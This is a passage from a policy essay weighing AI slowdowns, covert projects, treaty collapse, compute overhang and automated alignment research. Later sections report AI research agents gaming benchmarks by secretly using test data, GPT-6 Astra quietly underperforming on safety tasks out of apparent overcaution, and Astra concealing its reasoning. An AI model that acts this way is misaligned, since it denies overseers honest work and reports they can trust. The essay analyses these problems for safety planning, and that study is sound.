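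A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, even without a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest gains depend on the scale of training. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI used the same results to calculate a gain of 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the halt treaty's cap. If this is right, a small covert project and legal developers working under a low cap would both benefit less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

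But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for most of the progress. Better data can help small developers a lot. DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

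Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar breakthrough during a slowdown could make a cap obsolete before governments could renegotiate it.

### Covert projects

Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval, median about 0.5%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It says an American project could probably divert a similar share, though that estimate is based on less study.

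These numbers seem to conflict with the 1.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten says the two governments would fail to track, possibly because the percentages are shares of different totals. As a share of all the world's chips, 1.5% is just above the top of the interval, which is reasonable for a cautious estimate of everything inspectors might miss. But the post also applies the 1.5% to China's own compute. In Plan A, China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so 1.5% of its stock would be 0.12% of the world total, near the bottom of the interval.

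A project's exact share of world compute matters less than the yearly gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a project with 0.1% of world compute could match today's largest run in 6.3 years, and one with 1.4% could do so in 3.9. Fourteen times as many chips would therefore save less than two and a half years. Cutting the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times would delay either project by much more than that.

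A project that matched today's largest run would still need years of further research to build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of recursive self-improvement. A simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also suggests a long delay. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. A project with 1/200 of the compute would work at about 1/14 of full speed, and would need about 14 years to do a year's worth of unrestricted research.

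That calculation assumes the project gets no outside help, but it could learn a lot from legal research. One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much progress would leak to covert projects in usable form under three arrangements:

- 38% if companies publish all their training code and algorithms
- 24% if selected auditors see everything but pass on only agreed safety information
- 7% if the auditors work in near-total isolation

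The totals give equal weight to progress from algorithms and data and to progress from training compute. Progress from compute leaks only if someone steals a model's weights. The author's table labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the fractions of algorithmic progress "defended" under the three arrangements, but the arithmetic works only if these are the fractions leaked. With full publication, for example, half of 67% plus half of 10%, the share of weights that leak, comes to about 38%. If the label were correct, the most secretive arrangement would also leak the most.

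Plan A would publish all research, even though covert projects could use it, mainly so that outsiders can judge whether the research is safe. It estimates that 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions would then reach the wider world, compared with 40% if selected auditors filtered it and none if they worked in isolation. To limit what covert projects gain, the plan relies on bigger training runs instead of new algorithms, because those projects could use a leaked algorithm but not chips kept in a guarded building.

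The same author estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal within ten years, or comes close enough to force governments to respond. The team's modeling gives about a 10% chance that a covert project will reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. These estimates are compatible because a project could wreck the deal without staying hidden or reaching that level. Both depend heavily on the agreement keeping algorithmic progress slow.

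In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that legal projects under Plan A can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a possible covert one. Under a halt they would stand still, so even a very slow covert project might eventually pass them. But if the halt did stop research, the covert project would have nothing new to copy. A halt is therefore safer than Plan A if the ban on research works, but less safe if it doesn't.

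### How long agreements survive

Plan A gives the deal it describes about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7% a year. At this rate, two years of pacing would have about an 87% chance of lasting the full two years, while a halt would have only about a 13% chance of lasting 30 years. The annual risk could fall as governments get used to an agreement, or rise as the leaders who signed it leave office.

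If collapse and covert projects are independent risks, 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of deals would escape both for ten years. They are probably not independent, because discovering a covert project is one of the most likely reasons for a deal to collapse. The share would be 50% if every deal that a covert project overtook would have collapsed anyway, and 30% if the two never happened to the same deal.

Arms control offers some evidence on whether 50% is realistic. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, and its inspections worked for years. Russia still suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with warhead counts, and the treaty expired in 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement in the same way.

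The Iran nuclear deal failed much faster. It took effect in January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018 under a new president, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Verifying that a rival is complying doesn't help if a new leader thinks the deal itself is bad. Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

The Biological Weapons Convention has formally been in force since 1975, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program until the early 1990s. Other countries could withstand this violation because the Soviet Union never used the weapons against them on a large scale. They might not be able to withstand a violation of AI limits that secretly produced a superintelligence.

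The most encouraging case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now covers nearly every country. It combines inspections with a reward, access to peaceful nuclear technology. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Plan A also offers members a continuing reward, through shared AI and rapid growth. A halt would offer less, although members would keep existing models and narrow AI.

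Three of these four agreements were still formally in force after ten years, so 50% doesn't look especially optimistic. But four famous treaties are a small and unrepresentative sample, and AI is a harder case. Unlike enriching uranium, developing AI of a given capability gets three times cheaper every year. Also, a few extra warheads would have gained either superpower little, while a government might believe that superintelligence would let it win outright.

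An agreement that eventually collapses could still be useful. With a constant 6.7% risk of collapse each year, a ten-year agreement would last about 7.2 years on average. Whether those years leave the world safer depends on what people do with them and on how dangerous the race is when it starts again.

### Compute overhang

If the AI race resumed after a slowdown, it could move much faster than before. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centers while the agreement slows their progress on algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in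 2040.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps in research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't make it faster. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day, but it is less reassuring about 2033, because even a tenfold speed-up would leave governments only about five weeks to react.

How much compute speeds up research also determines how dangerous covert projects are, but in the opposite direction. The top row of the table is made up for comparison, the middle row uses the square-root rule from *Agreements Have a Clock*, and the bottom row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate.

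| Speed-up from 10 times the compute | How much slower a project with 1/200 of the compute would be | Speed-up of a race restarted with 100 times the compute | Speed-up with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3.2 times | 14 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5 times | 41 times | 25 times | 625 times |

The more chips matter, the slower covert projects would be, but the more dangerous the overhang. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's biggest developers to get there in a few months, so evidence that covert projects are dangerous is also evidence that the current race is dangerous.

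Davidson points out that as chips accumulated, companies would also publish algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a government breaking the deal could use them almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

How dangerous the overhang is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the overhang could turn a fairly manageable situation into a very dangerous one. So Plan A is a better bet for people who are pessimistic about the current race than for people who think it will probably turn out fine.

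### The threat to destroy each other's data centers

Plan A would address the overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival government to keep working. If the deal broke down, each side could shut off or seize the other's new data centers, or the owners could wreck them before leaving. Both countries would then rely on chip reserves that matched their shares before the deal.

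Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Plan A would build this vulnerability into a treaty and put the targets far from either country's cities. Kokotajlo says the aim is to provide a way out of a world war. He thinks other countries would take part in exchange for money and influence if Canada or Mongolia refused.

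Davidson doubts that the threat would work. With so many chips available, an intelligence explosion might finish before the other side had detected it and decided how to respond. The government breaking the deal could also send troops to defend its data centers, or copy its models elsewhere before the centers were destroyed. A third power would also complicate things, because if Europe caught up and put some data centers near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

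His main worry is that governments would back down from destroying a cheating rival's chips. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. Here, the threat of losing its own chips in return would discourage a government from destroying its rival's, which would protect the side that broke the deal. By 2040 the targets would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Carrying out the threat would then mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because in Plan A it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides fell back on their reserves.

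Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and considers this an advantage, because governments would bring up a cheap threat in every trade dispute. He argues that if governments decided not to carry out the threat, they would presumably have judged the danger tolerable. For example, he imagines a new American president who lets companies pursue superintelligence after real progress on alignment. Other countries are nervous but think it will probably be fine, so they let it happen.

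This answer depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his biggest concern about the plan is that regulators might approve something dangerous. A government that judged the danger correctly could still be unwilling to destroy its own economy. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy before anyone had checked it.

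The deal would also change who was likely to win if the threat failed. China would gain access to American algorithms and nearly catch up in compute, so Davidson thinks China could be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that such concessions could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. They could also end the deal sooner, because an American president who saw the lead shrinking every year would have a reason to leave early.

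### Building fewer chips

Governments could avoid much of the overhang by not building the extra chips. Davidson proposes freezing the construction of data centers and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with roughly the old stock of chips, and adding more would take time.

This has two serious drawbacks. Algorithms leak to covert projects much more easily than chips do, and nobody can uninvent them. Safer methods may also need more computing power. For instance, a model that reasons in readable text may be less efficient than one that reasons in numbers people can't follow. Developers with ten times the chips could use a method that was ten times less efficient without slowing down, but with a fixed stock of chips, the same choice would make everything ten times slower.

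Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more data centers later if better algorithms prove too risky, but would find it much harder to demolish data centers that the economy relied on. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along these lines.

A more drastic option is to decommission the world's existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to create superintelligence, which would give other governments much longer to notice and intervene. Scher and colleagues left this option out of their treaty because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

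Readers of Plan A also suggested destroying chip factories and their equipment. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more important. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside Plan A's huge legal data centers, but it could be decisive if the rest had been scrapped.

Dismantling the industry also wouldn't remove the need to slow research. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A country that wanted to break out would then have to rebuild only a tiny part of the dismantled industry.

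## Whether the time gained would make AI safer

If researchers learned nothing during a ten-year delay, the world would face the same danger ten years later, perhaps with a compute overhang as well. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to explain what people would do with the time, and they disagree most about whether AI systems could do the safety research.

A delay can also gain less time than its length suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Even Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Both estimates fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to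 gain, though they are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

### What makes a year of delay useful

One of Plan A's authors argues that the length of a slowdown is only a rough guide to how much it reduces risk. Three other things matter more directly: how much safety research AI systems do, how well that research applies to later systems, and how large a safety tax developers can bear.

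The author thinks solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. If so, ten more years of human research would complete only a small part of the work. AI would have to make safety research 20 times faster to fit 100 years of progress into five, and 200 times faster to fit in 1,000 years. This is why Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts instead of stopping at today's level. If alignment is much easier than the author thinks, human researchers might solve it without the risk of building more capable AI.

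Safety research on one kind of AI may also be of little use for the next. If the world had slowed AI development before anyone invented the transformer, safety researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned.

A safety tax is the extra cost, or loss of performance, that a developer accepts for a safer way of building AI. Companies in a race can accept only a small one without falling behind. If effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a method that needs ten times the compute sets its user back by about a year. A company three months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead by choosing a method that needed 1.8 times the compute. If an agreement made every developer accept the same tax, none would fall behind the others by using a safer method.

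Companies do sometimes make a small sacrifice for safety voluntarily. OpenAI scrapped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI gave up a product update, but it already had an earlier Astra on the market.

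Keeping models' reasoning in readable text could be a much larger burden, and it may improve safety less than its supporters hope. Readable reasoning is a good safeguard only if it reflects what the model is doing. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI said Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning, though not yet consistently on complicated problems.

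These factors explain how a five-year slowdown could be worth more than a ten-year one. In the author's example, the shorter slowdown reaches capable AI early but safely, puts it to work on the right kind of system and accepts a large safety tax. The longer one stops at a low level of capability and does little of this. As a made-up illustration, suppose AI makes research 20 times faster in the shorter slowdown and 80% of the results apply to later systems. That gives 5 × 20 × 0.8, or 80 years' worth of useful work. Ten years at human speed, with half the results still relevant, would give only 5. The shorter slowdown's advantage depends almost entirely on AI being able to do the research, because without any speed-up it would give 4 years' worth, slightly less than the longer one.

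Companies would also need a reason to do safety work. Under Plan A they would publish their research, so a competitor could copy a safety technique without paying for it. The author suggests large public subsidies for alignment. Another option is a temporary patent that would let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models for a while.

### One author's odds

The same author has used personal judgment to estimate the chance of a "great future" on three paths.

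| Path | Chance of a great future | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well for ten years | 95% | Regulators make good technical decisions, AI does much of the safety work, and developers pay safety taxes |
| Uniform ten-year slowdown | 50% | Harsh compute caps apply to safety research too, because regulators can't tell it apart from capabilities research |
| No slowdown | 20% | Companies keep racing |

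A crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, so the author thinks extra time helps even when people use it badly. Using it well adds another 45. A reader who doubts that AI can do reliable safety research would lower the 95%, possibly to less than 50%, because Plan A would also have produced far more capable AI by then. Someone who expects today's alignment methods to keep working would raise the 20%, which leaves less room for a slowdown to help.

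The 95% also applies only if the plan stays on course for ten years, and the Plan A team gives such a deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in that time. If a collapse returned the chance of a great future to 20%, an attempt at Plan A would have about a 58% chance of a great future, and an attempt at a uniform slowdown with the same risk of collapse would have a 35% chance. Plan A would still be the better choice on these numbers, but its advantage would be half as large.

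### How much time, and when

Amodei's case for a short delay depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models, whose misbehavior they can observe and try to fix. According to The Indian Express, he wants companies to use the time to run their operations better, improve alignment, test models more thoroughly and study what happens inside them (interpretability). A year or two sounds realistic for better operations and testing, but it is much harder to defend for alignment and interpretability, since nobody knows how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

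Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. The disagreement is partly about how much risk is acceptable. Cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 10% would be a large reduction, but Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. The disagreement is also partly about alignment itself, because Amodei also thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

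Scher and colleagues think alignment research is too immature for a managed slowdown. Their evidence is that developers have failed at much easier problems. In 2025, people could still trick leading models into producing content that their developers had tried to block, and nobody could confidently predict from a model's weights how it would act in a new situation. Regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either, so giving them control of the pace wouldn't be enough.

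They also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, studying today's models for another year or two could miss those problems completely, and so could studying AI as capable as top experts. Researchers would not see the problems during a halt at today's level either, so they would have to solve them largely in theory. The advantage of a halt is that nobody would build such a system in the meantime.

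Critics of an early pause worry that it would use up political support and any lead over rivals while researchers studied the wrong systems. Plan A says that a simple slowdown would probably be better than none, but that a badly run one could leave the world worse off. This suggests slowing down most when AI is capable enough to help with safety research and to show the problems that matter, but not yet capable enough to escape human control. With recursive self-improvement, AI could pass through that stage in months, so an extra year then might be as useful as several extra years earlier.

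Recognizing that stage in time is difficult. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend preparing the tools for a slowdown now and deciding later whether to use them. They want policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Waiting is safer if there will be a clear warning, but the inconclusive safety tests on Astra are a reason to doubt that there will be one.

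### Whether AI can do the safety research

Anthropic has produced some of the best evidence that the time gained can make AI safer. In an experiment published in April 2026, a small model had to teach a larger one which of two chat responses was better, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

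A larger study in August had better results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave Claude agents ten problems, including deception, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could not copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

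Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. The methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This gives some reason to hope that safety research will carry over to later systems, although superintelligence would differ from today's models in much more than size.

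Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted one. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from around 150 scored attempts while the humans could not revise their ideas. But the agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

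In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Diario TI reports that Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap across the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Plans for automated alignment depend on weaker models being able to do this kind of work, since each generation of AI would have to help align a more capable one. However, the test covered only those ten problems, and a model's safety depends on more than these.

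Monitors caught the agents breaking the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using test data or resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. That rate is manageable when a benchmark and a separate evaluator can expose false progress, but much of alignment research has no such check.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could make people confident in a dangerous system even if the AI doing the research has no hidden agenda. They say someone eventually has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of whether the next AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can test this directly by giving the AI a chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures and judge how much each one proves.

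Combining the evidence is hard because different studies can share the same mistake. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If there is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every test pass it, that chance rises to at least 10%, more than 300 times higher. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share flaws because they have the same weights and training.

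Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI's research to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes may also be too strange for anyone to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the correction could come too late, after someone has deployed a misaligned AI. A slowdown would give people more time to check AI's work, though extra time wouldn't help with arguments too complex for any human to follow.

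Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks humans working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. But he doesn't regard attempting Plan A as hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt. That switch depends on leaders accepting bad news after years of investment in the opposite conclusion.

### Astra's weaker work on safety

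On November 4, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research than on similar capabilities research, often without disclosing it. Its researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in the names, comments and documentation, which suggested either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

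Excessive caution is the most likely explanation for the gap. Leaving out Astra's open refusals reduced the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5, but leaving out every run with any ethical doubt in its reasoning reduced it to 0.75 points. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI found no evidence of strategic sabotage, though the company couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

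In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi collected researchers' reactions. One OpenAI employee thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply say it didn't want to help. Soares considered the underperformance the kind of surprise that shows developers don't understand their systems and should back off.

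Even the innocent explanation is a problem for automated safety research, because testing defenses often means building something that looks dangerous. Training a model to avoid harm may therefore make it worse at this work in particular. If the gap in OpenAI's test applied to research in general, AI would contribute about 1.6 times as much to capabilities as to safety. A delay without a limit on capabilities could then leave safety research further behind. Bensinger reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

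The investigation is some evidence that extra time can help. OpenAI noticed the problem on August 20 and launched Astra two weeks later. By early November, its researchers had measured the gap and found that it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. They had also eliminated the gap in an experiment by reversing the effect of one training dataset, but they still didn't know the exact cause.

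## Whether constraints speed up, redirect or stall innovation

A limit on frontier AI stops some innovation on purpose. The case for it depends on other innovation continuing, with researchers and investors still producing medicines, useful software and safer AI instead of giving up or moving abroad. D/acc and Tool AI depend on this premise most, because their supporters promise a steady supply of new technology in place of superintelligence. No government has yet slowed frontier AI for long, so most of the evidence on how limits affect innovation comes from rules on employment, privacy, medical research and pollution.

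### What the theories predict

The simplest theory is that rules reduce research by making products less profitable. A developer creates a product if the expected revenue is greater than the cost. Compliance raises the cost, restrictions on use can lower the revenue, and an unclear rule makes both harder to predict. Small companies should suffer most, because legal advice costs them nearly as much as a large company.

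The theory of directed technical change is about what researchers work on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modeled an economy that makes its goods from clean and dirty inputs. Each scientist chooses which kind of technology to improve, and every improvement builds on earlier ones. At first the dirty technology is better and has the larger market, so it attracts the research and pulls further ahead. A tax on dirty production or a subsidy for clean research can reverse this. How long the policy has to last depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

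- If ε is well above 1, a temporary policy is enough, because researchers will keep improving the clean technology once it is good enough to compete.
- If ε is only slightly above 1, the policy has to be permanent.
- If ε is below 1, the two inputs are complements, meaning that more of one increases the need for the other. The only way to prevent an environmental disaster is then to stop long-run growth.

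The longer a government waits to redirect research, the longer the clean technology takes to catch up. Suppose the clean technology is half as good as the dirty one, and whichever attracts the research improves by 20% a year. If the government redirects the research now, the clean technology catches up in 3.8 years. If it waits five years, the dirty technology will be five times as good, and catching up will take another 8.8 years.

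The same reasoning applies to Tool AI. If narrow, controllable systems are a close substitute for general ones, a few years of limits on general AI could create an industry that continued after the limits ended. If customers much prefer general agents, developers would return to building them as soon as they were allowed. If the best narrow tools must be built on a powerful general model, the two are complements, and limiting general AI would hold back the tools as well.

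The most optimistic theory is the Porter hypothesis, which the economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2010) distinguish three versions in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*. The weak version is that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovate. The strong version is that this innovation often more than covers the cost of complying, so the rules make companies more competitive. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a pollution tax, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a particular technology.

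Economists have objected that if an innovation were profitable, companies would already be pursuing it. Defenders of the strong version reply that managers put off projects with immediate costs and distant benefits, and may not notice where they are wasting resources. Companies may also spend too little on research that competitors can copy, in which case a rule requiring them all to invest could leave them all better off.

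| Theory | Total innovation | Work on permitted methods | Regulated companies' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | Falls | Falls or stays the same | Fall |
| Directed technical change | Could rise or fall | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Weak Porter hypothesis | Could rise or fall | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Strong Porter hypothesis | Usually rises | Rises | Often rise |

### Where innovation fell

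When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold, as if companies were avoiding growth. Small and large companies differ in many other ways, so the researchers also studied how companies responded when demand rose in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Companies normally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less.

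Aghion and colleagues fit an economic model to the data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model, but the weak response to rising demand is good evidence that a sudden jump in obligations discourages innovation. The rules also changed the direction of research. Only incremental patents declined, because a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to attempt something big enough to justify the cost. Research shifted toward labor-saving technology as well.

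Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models could encourage this preference for big steps in AI, because the delay would be the same whether a new model was slightly better or far better. Developers might then build fewer models with larger jumps between them, which would give safety researchers less chance to learn from each step.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages new products also prevents some that would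 have succeeded. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the value consumers get from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google probably removed most of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced new technical standards for apps, then began its first mass removal in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, where the law also applied, had no similar drop.

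This is a serious problem for the study because it has no comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because Apple charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it had fewer neglected apps for a new law to push out. A survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues isn't affected by Google's clear-out. One developer in seven reported removing an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. The law probably reduced innovation, but by less than the Play Store figures suggest. The surviving apps also became less intrusive, which was the law's aim, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

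### Where research moved or changed direction

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, though scientists could still use other money. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's core articles. They compared these with citations to early papers on RNA interference, a breakthrough from the same period that the policy did not affect.

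American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall in 2001–2003, and recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities found other funding and recovered almost completely. Americans who collaborated with scientists abroad also had smaller declines than those who didn't. The policy therefore slowed the field for two or three years and then mostly changed who did the work and who they worked with.

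Researchers could probably get around an AI limit that covered only one country in a similar way, by moving or collaborating across borders. A compute cap would be harder to escape than a funding rule, because private funders can replace a grant but can't legally pay for a banned training run. Moving a frontier data center abroad also takes much longer than starting a collaboration.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 constrained companies much more tightly. High-income countries agreed to cut CFCs, industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 50% by 1998, and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes, and compared them with those that mentioned similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. By this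 comparison, the agreement led to a 400% increase in patents and a 500% increase in articles. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' trend before the agreement more closely, gave increases of about 135% and 180%.

Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually after the Montreal Protocol, with no sudden spike. That is evidence against the common account that the treaty succeeded because the industry already had substitutes, since companies hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market. Scientists had known about the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out how toxic they were and adapt them to refrigerators and air conditioners. An American ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays, passed in 1977, had prompted no comparable research, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays.

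This is strong evidence that a binding agreement can redirect research, but weaker evidence about total innovation, because some of the chemists may have left other useful projects. The first target was also modest. The research it prompted made further cuts cheaper, which helped governments agree to a complete ban in the 1990 and 1992 amendments.

The staged treaty that Scher and colleagues offer as an alternative to an immediate halt could work in the same way if early limits led to real progress on safer AI. But AI developers have no list of safe replacements for superintelligence comparable to the list of molecules chemists could try in 1987, so a treaty might prompt a lot of research without producing a safe replacement.

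### Whether rules can pay for themselves

Pollution rules are the main test of the Porter hypothesis, and the evidence for its weak version is fairly good. Ambec and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which a 1% rise in companies' pollution-control costs went with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but the total number of patents did not clearly change. Later studies that counted only environmental patents found a positive link. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which combines results from 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. This is the pattern to expect if rules mainly redirect research.

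The strong version has less support. Most early studies found that environmental rules reduced productivity, though later results are more mixed. Oil refineries around Los Angeles, for example, were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules.

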